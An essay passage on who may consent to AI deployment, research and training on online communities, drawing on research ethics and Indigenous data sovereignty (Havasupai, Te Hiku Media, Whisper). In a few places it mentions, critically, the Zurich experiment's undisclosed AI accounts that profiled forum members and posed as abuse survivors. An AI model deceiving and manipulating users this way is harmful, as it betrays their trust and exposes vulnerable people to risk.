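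Some critics doubt that anyone can give group consent. *Collective consent in networks* (2021) argues that a group can consent only if it is unified and robust enough to act as an agent, and that group consent is generally unsuitable for data on social networks because the data reveals too much about other people and informed consent would require too much knowledge. The paper concludes that only a democratic society as a whole could consent to such data use, and recommends combining legislation with distributed consent. Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, raised a similar problem for geneticists, who cannot identify the populations they study before the research begins. The social groups that could answer for those populations would take on risks that their own approval cannot protect them from.

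Many online communities are better organised than the populations geneticists study. The philosopher Peter French contrasts a mere collection, such as the people at a bus stop, with an organisation that has official roles and a way of making decisions. A wiki with elected administrators is clearly an organisation. The people commenting under a news article are closer to a mere collection, and a deployer who claims to have their permission has probably invented it. A subreddit falls in between, because it has rules and moderators but often no way for members to decide anything together. Its members may still hold a joint right, since on Raz's account a shared interest is enough, but they cannot waive it without a way to decide together. Juengst's point about protection also applies, since a forum's approval does not make a dangerous chatbot safe.

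The last objection is legal. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent comes from the person the data is about and must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A later EU law, the Data Governance Act, encourages data cooperatives, which help members negotiate over data and may settle conflicts when the data concerns several of them. But its recital 31 states that GDPR rights are personal and nobody can waive them.

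A German employment case suggests that a collective agreement can restrict what an employer does with an employee's data but cannot reduce the employee's legal protection. The employer and its works council, which represents the staff, had agreed that only certain employee data could go to a software company's servers in the United States, as Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 125* reports. In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that data processing under such agreements must still meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements. According to a bulletin from that court, Germany's Federal Labour Court then found that the employer had sent more data than the agreement allowed and that this was not necessary. The labour court treated the employee's loss of control over the data as damage.

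The GDPR does not always require individual consent either. Companies often train AI on personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent. This use has been disputed, but on 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a position that would write it into the regulation, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as a simplification. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. If it passes, companies will have a firmer legal basis for training on forum members' posts without asking, but this will not mean that the members have consented.

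### Two permissions for two kinds of effect

These arguments support requiring a deployer to get the community's permission for what alters the shared space and an individual's consent for what it does to that person. A deployment that does both needs both. In Borges's chats, the group would decide whether Liv may be present, and each member would decide whether Liv may store what that member says.

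On this view, an AI account that posts in a forum needs the community's permission even if everyone it answers has agreed. Whether it also needs each person's consent depends on what it does. A labelled bot that answers a question about bicycle gears does nothing to the asker that another member wouldn't. The Zurich accounts profiled people and lied to them, which the moderators could not have permitted on anyone's behalf. The case is harder if a forum votes to admit unlabelled bots and announces this prominently. Regulars who keep posting have arguably agreed to the risk of deception, but a newcomer asking in a panic about an overdose has probably not read the announcement.

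Search features such as Reddit Answers rework members' words and may also draw readers away from the forum, so on this view they need permission from both the members and the community. But individual refusals are hard to honour. If one of 30 people in a thread opts out, the software can skip her posts, but the replies may still reveal what she said, and the summary may leave out an important correction she made.

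AI moderation needs the community's permission because it changes how the whole forum runs. It also removes particular people's posts, and a rule that people must consent to whatever is done to them individually would, taken literally, require spammers to consent to the spam filter. Individual consent could instead be required only for acts that would wrong someone without it. Removing a post under legitimate rules, with a chance to appeal, does not wrong its author. But this approach requires settling what wrongs people before deciding whose consent is necessary, and a member who thinks no machine should judge her will not accept that an AI does her no wrong by removing her post.

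When AI edits what members make, the view works best if the work is clearly one member's or clearly shared. A translation that appears under one member's name presents the AI's wording as hers, so she should be able to refuse it. A help page written by sixty volunteers belongs to no one of them, so the wiki's community should decide whether a program may rewrite it. But many pages have one contributor who wrote nearly everything and several who fixed commas, and the view gives the main contributor no more say than the others.

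Training is the hardest case. A model that learns from posts uses individual members' words, and one that imitates a community's norms also uses something the members made together, so a company seems to need permission from both the individuals and the community. Many of the people who wrote the posts left years ago, and refusing does little to protect those whom other people's posts describe. Neither permission covers the ex-husband in the divorce forum. He is not a member, so the community cannot speak for him, and no company is likely to find him and ask. Ruhaak would leave some decisions to the law, especially irreversible ones that affect more than one person, and training on his story is one of these. Without such a law, a company can remove identifying details or leave out threads about other people's lives. Either would partly protect him, but he still would not have consented.

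## What does research ethics say about community permission?

Research ethics separates a community's permission from its members' individual consent. Medical researchers needed the distinction for studies that affect whole villages, schools or ethnic groups, and they have argued for decades over who may give a community's permission and whether a study can go ahead without it.

### From protecting persons to protecting communities

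In the second half of the twentieth century, ethicists writing about experiments on people focused mainly on individual participants and vulnerable groups. Genetics research showed that this was not enough. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, give the example of research on the genes behind breast cancer in Ashkenazi Jews. Even if researchers keep every participant anonymous, naming the community in print may lead people to discriminate against any Ashkenazi Jew, including those who never took part. A group may also object to later uses of what its members gave, as the Havasupai tribe did when scientists used blood from a diabetes project in other studies.

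In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, the bioethicists Weijer and Emanuel (2000) propose a way to decide which communities need which protections. They sort communities into types by the features that matter to research, then match protections to each type by working out which features each protection depends on. Under their scheme, researchers should consult some communities and also get their consent, only consult others, and give the rest no added protection. The protections differ because researchers cannot get permission from a group that has nobody to give it, or consult one they cannot reach.

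Tindana, Singh and colleagues (2007), in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, reproduce Weijer and Emanuel's list of ten features of a community. Four are cultural: a common history and traditions, a culture that covers much of life, shared ideas about health, and members who see themselves as a community. Four are organisational: a legitimate political authority, representatives, a way to set health care priorities, and a communication network. The last two are a shared location and a common economy or shared resources. Consent depends mainly on political authority, by which Weijer and Emanuel mean something like a mayor or a tribal council with the power to make decisions that bind members.

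Only one of the ten features concerns place, so an online community can have most of the others. A large wiki probably comes closest to qualifying for both consent and consultation. It has written policies, discussion pages, articles that are a shared resource and, in some cases, elected administrators. Its editors can debate a proposed AI tool in public and record a decision.

A subreddit has a name, a history, its own jargon and moderators who can enforce rules. Researchers can consult it through a pinned post, although people who arrive from a search engine may never see the post. The moderators can consent for the subreddit only if their authority extends to experiments on members, and few subreddits have settled whether it does.

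On a Discord server of 30 friends, the owner has the technical power to add a bot, but the others may not accept that power as authority over them. This hardly matters, because the friends can discuss the bot and each say yes or no.

The people who use a hashtag often have no officers, no list of members and no way to talk to each other as a group. Some may use it only to mock the others. *India's Conception of Community Data and Addressing Concerns for Access to Justice* describes a related objection to an Indian proposal for community rights over data: people grouped by an algorithm have not necessarily agreed to count as a community. The scheme would give most hashtags no added protection. One exception is #hcsmca, the hashtag of a Twitter community that discussed Canadian health care. Gilbert, the moderator of r/AskHistorians, talked about studying this community on the CITI Program's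 research-ethics podcast *Engaging with Online Communities*. Its members included patients who had taken part in medical studies and had firm views on how researchers should treat them.

The scheme gives the least organised groups the least protection. People who describe sexual assaults under a hashtag are at least as easy to hurt as the editors of a wiki, but they have nobody to refuse on their behalf. Their protection has to come entirely from individual consent and limits on what researchers may do.

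### Gatekeepers in cluster randomised trials

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups to different treatments. For example, they might put an AI moderator on 20 randomly chosen subreddits and leave 20 others unchanged. Individual consent is difficult in these trials because researchers often assign the groups before they know who is in them, and because people may not be able to avoid the treatment easily, as when a village's water supply is treated.

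An early solution was to ask a "gatekeeper", someone with the power to make the group available, to consent for everyone in it. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise programme, for example, teachers accepted the programme on behalf of their pupils, whether or not the parents had agreed to let researchers assess the children. Gallo and colleagues reject this approach because one person normally consents for another only if the other cannot decide and the proxy knows that person's wishes and values well. Most members of a village or a workplace can decide for themselves, and most gatekeepers hardly know them.

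Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct*, turned this position into guidance, which a panel of 19 people agreed without a vote. A researcher who follows it would take roughly these steps:

1. Submit the trial to a research ethics committee.
2. Identify the participants. They are the people who receive the treatment, whose surroundings the study directly manipulates, with whom researchers interact to collect data about them, or whose identifiable private information researchers obtain.
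3. Get each participant's informed consent before treating them or collecting their data. The committee may waive this only if the study would otherwise be unfeasible and poses no more than minimal risk.
4. Get the gatekeeper's permission to enrol the group, if the trial may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide.
5. Consult the group about the study's design, conduct and reporting if its interests are substantially at stake.

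A gatekeeper's refusal keeps the group out of the trial, but permission only allows the researchers to approach its members. Researchers may reject suggestions from the consultation if they have good reasons.

A gatekeeper has authority only if the role includes the power to make this kind of decision and the members recognise that power. Gallo and colleagues would check for recognition by finding out whether the people affected are broadly satisfied with the gatekeeper making such decisions. They add that a group that is not a well-defined community usually has no legitimate gatekeeper. In that case, they say, researchers should consult the members, and should neither seek a supposed gatekeeper's permission nor rely on it.

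On a forum, anyone whose post an experimental bot answers is clearly a participant. Someone who only reads is harder to classify. An AI moderator that changes everything they see manipulates their surroundings directly, but a few bot replies to other people may not. Weijer and colleagues say that leaflets and posters can show respect for people whose consent a research ethics committee has waived, but do not count as consent. A pinned post should be treated the same way.

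The Ottawa Statement is guidance rather than law. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* examined the literature that cites it and concluded that it needs an update.

### Consultation in emergency research

American law goes further and sometimes allows risky research on people who have not consented. Doctors who want to test a treatment for cardiac arrest cannot ask an unconscious patient, and by the time they find a relative it may be too late. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, lets an ethics committee waive consent in such cases if an independent physician agrees. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the experimental one must have a prospect of directly benefiting the patient, and the study must be impractical without the waiver.

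Before such a trial, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. They must publish the results afterwards. During the trial, they must try to reach a representative or relative in time to ask about the patient's participation, and must tell the patient or family about the study as soon as they can. The patient can then leave the trial.

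Researchers must fulfill all of these duties, but they are not bound by the community's opinion. According to Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, the FDA expects researchers to seek and consider the community's input but does not require them to follow it. In principle, an ethics committee could approve a trial that everyone at a public meeting opposed.

The regulation is a poor precedent for a deployer who wants to replace members' consent with a consultation thread. It requires consultation in addition to a strict list of conditions, the most important of which is that nobody can ask the patient for consent. Most forum members can be asked by direct message.

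Consultation without a veto can also fail. Steel recounts two trials of an HIV prevention drug in the early 2000s, one in Cambodia and one in Cameroon. The Cambodian team held many public meetings, but sex workers wanted insurance that would continue after the trial, which the American funder could not provide, and they came to feel that the team was stonewalling them. Activists and the press took up both cases, false rumours spread, and the two governments cancelled the trials, even though the communities had no formal right to refuse them. International guidelines that Steel cites advise researchers and communities to agree in advance who will have the final say. Such an agreement would also help a moderator team that is about to open a thread on AI.

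### Does research need a community's permission at all?

Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks research rarely needs community permission beyond obeying the law. Nearly every study affects bystanders, even if it only makes parking near the clinic harder. If each bystander had a right to refuse, research would end, and so would most of ordinary life, since drivers impose a small risk on every pedestrian they pass. Steel accepts that communities may collectively decide what risks to allow, but argues that in a democracy they already do so through legislation, so researchers who follow the law have the community's permission.

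Steel also doubts that anyone can say which community should decide. A French trial tested whether an antibiotic could prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The result mattered to gay men outside the trial, so perhaps they should have had a say. But antibiotic resistance can spread to anyone who is sexually active, so the same argument applies to all sexually active people.

This is a serious argument about medicine, which legislators have regulated in detail, but it is less convincing about AI on forums, which laws often barely cover. A legislature that has never considered whether a chatbot may pose as a member of a support group has not really given permission for it. A large forum's members also live under many governments, some of them undemocratic. If researchers obtain a community's permission by following its legitimate rules, a forum's own rules should count for something,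 provided the people who made them had the standing to do so. In that case, Steel's argument may support the moderators of r/changemyview, who had banned undisclosed AI before the Zurich researchers arrived.

Steel's advice for places without a legitimate government is easier to apply to online communities. Steel compares such a place to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Researchers may proceed if delay would do harm and few people would object because of their values, as with a study of reflective roof coatings that keep houses cool. They should hold back if they do not know whether a fair political process would accept the study. On a forum with no way to make collective decisions, this advice would allow a spam filter but rule out an AI that pretends to be a survivor of abuse.

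### Rules for research online

When academics began studying people on the internet, some thought the old ethical rules no longer applied, while others wanted to update them. The Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Conducting Research in Online Communities"* notes that blogs, chatrooms and multiplayer games may each call for a different answer.

Hudson and Bruckman (2004), in *"Go Away"*, tested how people in public chatrooms react to being studied. The researchers were thrown out of 29 percent of the rooms they entered without saying why they were there, and about 63 percent of those where they announced that they were recording the conversation for research. When they invited people to opt in, only four of 766 did.

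The other 762 did not necessarily object. A stranger had interrupted their conversation with a request, and ignoring it was the easiest response. The removals are better evidence of hostility, but one irritated person with the power to eject visitors may have made the decision for a whole room. The figures can also support opposite arguments. A researcher might ask an ethics committee to waive consent because obtaining it in chatrooms is plainly unfeasible. The committee might reply that people who throw researchers out have already refused.

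The Association of Internet Researchers publishes the best-known ethical guidelines for internet research. The current version, from 2020, gives researchers questions to work through and few fixed rules. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) cites the guidelines on people's expectations of privacy and on "contextual integrity", the idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. It also cites their warning that debriefing, or telling people afterwards what a study did to them, has practical limits when participants are numerous or anonymous.

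Sen and colleagues want stricter standards for what they call social challenge studies. In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. A social challenge study deliberately exposes people or communities to a risk such as deception, loss of privacy or disruption of a group. Their examples include the Zurich experiment and a University of Minnesota project. In the Minnesota project, researchers sent flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them, to see whether they would catch it.

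Medical challenge studies require proof that no safer method would work, public engagement in proportion to the risk, protection for third parties and a right to withdraw at any time. A secret bot on a public forum fails to meet most of these requirements. Sen and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to an interaction with a bot if they think it is a person, and that the researchers cannot control who reads its posts. They therefore have no equivalent to the isolation that protects third parties from infected volunteers in a medical study.

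The comparison also encourages researchers to measure harm they would otherwise assume doesn't exist. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment on surveys that ask people whether they agree with conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories rose by 3 percent after people took the survey, but the effect mostly disappeared when each question offered an ordinary explanation as an alternative. The researchers found this increase only because they followed up with the same people weeks later.

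In the CITI Program interview, Gilbert says that researchers whose experiments interfere with a community should first get the moderators' permission. If the study is risky for individuals, they should also tell each person afterwards and let that person withdraw their data. Gilbert dismisses the complaint that notifying everyone is impractical, because a team that can message thousands of people by bot can use the same bot to notify them.

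Gilbert would make an exception for researchers who would be in danger if they disclosed their work. A transgender researcher who studies transphobia on a hostile forum may face harassment if the members find out, and the moderators would probably refuse permission for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Without the exception, moderators could veto any scrutiny of their own communities. The exception would not have helped the Zurich team, because disclosure would not have put them in danger.

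### Are moderators like village elders or head teachers?

Samia Hurst, the Swiss bioethicist who sided with the moderators of r/changemyview, explains in the Horizons interview that the duty to get consent from a community's authority was originally meant for rural communities and now applies to schools as well. In each case, somebody is responsible for protecting the space, and researchers need that person's consent before they enter. Hurst thinks moderators have taken on the same responsibility, so researchers should get their consent too.

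Their permission would be only one requirement. Hurst would waive individual consent only if the risks were no greater than those of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge was worth it. The researchers would also have to debrief participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst says that the AI's role as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the Zurich study from counting as low-risk, but admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

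*Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* reports on interviews in North West Cameroon, where each community has a traditional ruler called a *fon*, whom people regard as the embodiment of their ancestors. Most interviewees thought the *fon* should consent to medical research before anyone else. A scientist who had worked there for years said that people tend to accept when leaders ask them to take part.

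No moderator has that kind of influence, which weakens the claim that moderators speak for their members. The advantage is that members will readily object to a chatbot the moderators introduce, whereas a villager may find it hard to refuse a study that the *fon* has approved.

Under the Ottawa Statement, whether someone can give permission for a community depends on whether their role covers the decision and whether members accept that it does. Moderators are usually unelected, but this does not rule them out, because a *fon* is also unelected and pupils do not elect their head teachers. However, a head teacher's role is written into law and contracts, and a head teacher who abuses it can be dismissed. A moderator's role is vaguer, and members who accept that moderators may delete insults have not necessarily accepted that they may enrol everyone in an experiment.

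Leaving an online community is also much easier than leaving a village, where someone who dislikes the *fon*'s decision would have to give up a home. This makes the moderators' authority less oppressive and gives members who stay some responsibility for staying. But members cannot leave over an experiment they do not know about. In a secret study, they therefore depend more on the moderators' permission for protection, even though they cannot check how the moderators use their power to grant it.

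Anonymity is a larger difference. A teacher knows which pupils are struggling, and Gallo and colleagues think people with such duties of care may rightly stop researchers from approaching someone a study would harm. Moderators see only usernames and may not know that a regular is 14 or suicidal, so they can protect the forum as a whole much better than they can protect any particular member. Anonymity also makes it hard for researchers to find out whether members accept the moderators' authority.

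Even in villages, one authority's approval may not be enough. In malaria trials in Mali, researchers treated community consent as the first of several stages. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* argues that such a process works only if each social unit consulted can veto the study. *Community engagement and ethical global health research* reports that on the Thailand-Myanmar border, approval from the government or one political faction made others suspicious and hindered recruitment. Forum members who are already feuding with their moderators could react the same way.

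Hurst's comparison therefore fits refusals better than permissions. Moderators who refuse a secret experiment are enforcing rules that members can read, and the members lose little. But approving one exposes people the moderators cannot identify to risks those people have not heard of.

### Researchers are bound, companies mostly are not

These rules apply to research, which Weijer and colleagues define as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Work meant only to improve a local service generally falls outside that definition. A company that tests two chatbots on a forum to see which one keeps people online longer can call this product development, and usually no ethics committee will review it. The main US regulations on human research cover studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA's rules bind private companies, but only for products such as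 drugs and medical devices.

An advertising agency could therefore have run the Zurich accounts without consulting an ethics committee, though it would still have broken Reddit's rules. Researchers sometimes complain that this is backwards, because people who plan to publish what they learn face more obstacles than people who plan to keep it secret.

Companies have the same reasons as researchers to ask a community's permission. A false story about abuse does the same damage to trust whether a professor or a marketing department posts it. Researchers can sometimes proceed without consent because the public will benefit from the knowledge and an independent committee has checked that the risk is small. A company that keeps its results private and answers to no such committee can offer neither justification, so ethically it has less excuse than a university for skipping the members' consent.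 But research rules seldom apply to such a company, so any obligation to ask will have to come from legislation, the platform or the community's own rules.

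## What does Indigenous data sovereignty add?

Research ethics treats a community's permission as a protection that researchers owe to the people they study. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, permission rests on a people's existing right to govern information about itself, wherever that information is stored. Outsiders who want to use the information need the people's agreement.

### Who decides, and over what?

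Indigenous data sovereignty builds on the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007). Article 3 recognises these peoples' right to self-determination, which includes choosing their own political status and pursuing their own development. Article 18 recognises their right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Under Article 19, states are to consult them in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. The people must be able to decide without pressure, before the state acts and with knowledge of what it plans to do.

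The requirement is stronger in some articles than in others. Article 10 prohibits relocating a people without its consent, whereas Article 19 only obliges states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Article 19's wording leaves room for dispute over whether a state may go ahead if it consults sincerely and is refused.

In the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, the articles most relevant to data concern culture. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, literatures and genetic resources. Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. These articles cover recordings of a language more clearly than a hospital's admission figures. The Declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall mainly on states. However, a UN Human Rights Council document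 also applies the consent standard to industry activities that affect Indigenous culture.

First Nations in Canada had applied similar ideas to data nine years earlier, in 1998, when the steering committee of a health survey drew up principles known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which now looks after the principles, explains them in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*. A community owns its information collectively, just as an individual owns personal information. It may seek control over every stage of research that affects it, and it must have access to data about itself, whoever holds it. Possession means physical control of the data, which lets a community enforce its ownership. Each First Nation decides how to apply the principles, and some have passed their own privacy laws or set up committees to review research.

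*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) presents principles for Indigenous peoples worldwide that began at a 2018 workshop in Botswana. Advocates of open data already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These make data easier to share but do not address who should benefit. CARE adds collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under CARE, Indigenous nations and communities set the rules for their data and take part in decisions about data that others hold. The principles cover data about land and wildlife, oral histories, and health and commercial records about individuals.

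In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga approved its *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter* in 2016. The charter covers data that Māori produce and data about Māori or the environments they have relationships with. It states that Indigenous data is subject to the laws of the nation it came from, whereas governments usually hold that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. The charter also supports the authority of *iwi*, or tribes, over their data. Where no Māori body has a mandate to govern a dataset, the network offers its members' expertise.

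The network's later principles, which *Respectful Handling of Data* reproduces, require free, prior and informed consent for the collection and use of all Māori data. Under these principles, "less defined types of consent" call for stronger governance, so later uses of the data need more oversight when the original agreement was vaguer.

### What the Havasupai agreed to

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona and had about 650 registered members in 2010. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, their tribal council authorised researchers from Arizona State University in May 1990 to look for a genetic link to diabetes, which was widespread in the tribe. About 100 members gave blood the next month, and the researchers collected more over the following years. In its lawsuit, the tribe counted nearly 400 samples from more than 180 donors, according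 to *Informed consent process at center of another suit*.

The consent forms said that the blood samples would be used to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had talked only about diabetes. They found no genetic link to diabetes and never told the tribe this. Scientists then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and shared them with other researchers.

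Much of this was formally in order. The university's ethics board had approved both the diabetes and the schizophrenia research, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* notes that the consent form's wording would have permitted the additional studies.

The tribe found out in 2003. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma among its members, and a finding about inbreeding would reflect on all of them. In the migration research, the researchers used members' own blood to support a rival account of the tribe's origins. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explains that the tribe's own account grounds its sovereignty and its claim to be the guardian of the Canyon. One donor also told the journalist Bommersbach that she no longer goes to the village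 clinic, where the researchers had taken her blood.

The tribe and its members sued in 2004 for a total of $75 million. Much of the litigation was about procedure. A state court ruled against them for failing to follow the rules on giving notice of a claim, and they appealed (*Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents*, Arizona Court of Appeals, 2008). The parties settled in April 2010, and the 41 individual plaintiffs shared $700,000. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced that the university had apologised and would return the samples. The two sides would also seek funding for a clinic and a high school, and members could apply for scholarships. The settlement set no precedent on whether researchers need a tribe's permission.

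Better consent forms would have prevented only part of the harm. A donor who thought she was helping to cure diabetes had not agreed to schizophrenia research, whatever she signed. The researchers could have fixed that by writing a clearer form or asking her again. But even if every donor had understood and welcomed the migration study, its results would still have concerned the origins of the whole tribe, including members who gave no blood, and no donor had the authority to expose the others to that. The council might have had that authority, but it had authorised only diabetes research.

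Individual consent also gave nobody a way to track which laboratory had a donor's blood ten years later. The tribe could have refused the later studies if it had held the samples itself or had a contract requiring the university to ask before each new use. The settlement reflected both kinds of injury, giving money to the individual plaintiffs and returning the blood to the tribe.

In *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, Drabiak-Syed argues that researchers should count harms to a group, its culture and its dignity among the risks of a study. One worry is that this lets a people suppress true findings it dislikes. But to object, the Havasupai needed only the right to withhold their own blood from research on human migration, not a veto over that research. Scientists could have studied migration with samples from people who agreed.

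### How Te Hiku Media taught a computer Māori

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, now also builds AI. It belongs collectively to five local tribes, according to its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022). In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that started the station's move into digital media and confirmed its purpose of passing on the living language.

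The station's archive of recordings went back more than 20 years. The local tribes gave the station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, permission to digitise them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Jones and its technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, did not want to put the recordings on Facebook or YouTube, whose terms would have let the companies use them, so Te Hiku built its own platform.

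Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, because few people knew the language well enough. Te Hiku wanted software to do it, but speech recognition needs thousands of recordings matched with text. It therefore had people read prepared sentences aloud, which even learners could do, in a competition that The Spinoff dates to 2018. Te Hiku contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. The first model trained on them was 86 percent accurate.

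One contributor, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She recalled Te Hiku's promise that it would act as a guardian of the recordings and that the speakers would still own their audio.

The elders decided the purpose, the tribes permitted use of the archive, and each speaker chose whether to record. The $5,000 prize may have put some pressure on individuals, since a paddler whose team wanted the money might have found it awkward to decline. But reading a prepared sentence aloud reveals little about the reader, so each person risked little.

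Te Hiku shares its work under Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori word for guardianship. An organisation that wants the data must respect Māori values, stay within the bounds of the speakers' consent and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. Te Hiku has a separate licence for Papa Reo, a service that lets other software use its language tools. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), this licence prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.

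The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also provides that whoever submits data to the service remains the data's guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it for improvements. A school could therefore have its recordings transcribed without giving up control of them.

As of 2022, no other organisation had used the data licence, and there were doubts about whether anyone could enforce it. Te Hiku has parted ways with data scientists who, in Jones's words, "just want access to our data". But it does share Māori data with others, such as a researcher in the Cook Islands who built on it to train a model for a related language. That model reached about 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

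Outside companies have been less welcome. When Duolingo sought Māori recordings for language-learning tools, Mahelona compared the request to taking Māori land and selling it back to its owners. New Zealand's schools had once beaten Māori children for speaking their language, and the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90 percent to 12 percent within a generation.

OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper without needing recordings from Te Hiku. It used 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released the model in September 2022. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that the audio included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times as much as the competition had gathered. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison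 (2023) quotes, they ask where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and openly release the result.

A user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* (mmitchell) that OpenAI work with Māori on how it may use their data, then retrain Whisper without the Māori language and re-release it. Retraining would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Te Hiku's licence binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop a company from using Māori speech it finds elsewhere on the web.

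### Labels and servers

Communities often have no copyright in recordings of their own culture. *TK Licenses* describes how this problem shaped Local Contexts' work on tools for traditional knowledge, which began in 2008 with licences inspired by Creative Commons. Local Contexts now offers digital labels that a community can attach to material in a museum or database to state where it came from and the conditions for using it. Kukutai gives the example of the Passamaquoddy tribe's labels on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Three Māori tribes have labelled entries in a national biodiversity database. The labels have no legal force, but a researcher who ignores the conditions cannot claim to have been unaware of them.

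Under the CARE principles, every dataset should include something similar. According to Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles*, the accompanying records should state the data's provenance and purpose, and any limits on secondary use, including those that come from consent. If the Havasupai samples had carried such a record, the scientists who received them from Arizona State would have known that the tribe had approved only diabetes research.

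Other Māori organisations are working on possession. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, June 2026) reports on Te Pā Tūwatawata, a decentralised storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of the government's systems and run by Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of tribal leaders. *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) finds that growing recognition of Māori rights is reshaping how the country handles data. The law has moved more slowly. Kukutai noted in 2024 that New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy.

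### Who speaks for a people?

Indigenous communities also disagree about who may decide. When the translation company Lionbridge wanted to work with the Māori language, Te Hiku accused it of digital colonisation. The Māori technologist Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, replied that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but argued that no one person or tribe owns Māori, and that campaigners had fought for everyone to use it. Taiuru also had a more basic objection to both organisations, based on a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash and uses it against her will. Taiuru reads the story as a warning about voice recordings.

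Te Hiku has a conflict of interest, since it gains when its competitors stay out, but unlike a foreign company, it answers to five tribes. The tribes' authority is strongest over the dialects and archives of the far north and does not obviously extend to Māori everywhere. Taiuru's point about ownership doesn't help Lionbridge much, because if no single tribe owns the language, no single tribe can give a company permission to take it.

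Consultation is difficult even within the five tribes, because Te Hiku reports that 84 percent of their members live outside the far north. A meeting of elders can therefore leave out most of the people the language belongs to, even if the elders can speak about it with great authority.

Under the Declaration, the people concerned settle such questions themselves, choosing their representatives and determining their own membership. This keeps outsiders from picking whichever leader is most likely to agree, but a deployer still has no rule to follow when two Māori bodies give different answers. One of the Local Contexts labels marks material in which several communities have rights, so a company that sees it at least knows that one community's consent will not be enough.

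### Should other online communities borrow these ideas?

The case against extending Indigenous data sovereignty to online communities starts with the source of its authority. The Declaration grounds that authority in peoplehood and self-determination, and its preamble cites the colonisation and dispossession of Indigenous lands. Ruckstuhl argues that outsiders now treat data as colonisers treated land, as belonging to no one. A model railway forum has no such history and no laws of its own older than the state. Its members can also leave, whereas someone born Havasupai cannot stop being affected by claims about Havasupai ancestry.

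Carroll and colleagues make this distinction even among groups of Indigenous people. They call Indigenous peoples and their nations "rightsholders", whereas businesses, charities and other groups in which Indigenous people take part do not hold inherent sovereignty. A Discord server for learners of Māori would not hold it either. Its moderators could allow a labelled practice bot in their chat, but if members had posted recordings of their tribe's elders, the moderators could not consent on the tribe's behalf to a company training AI on the recordings.

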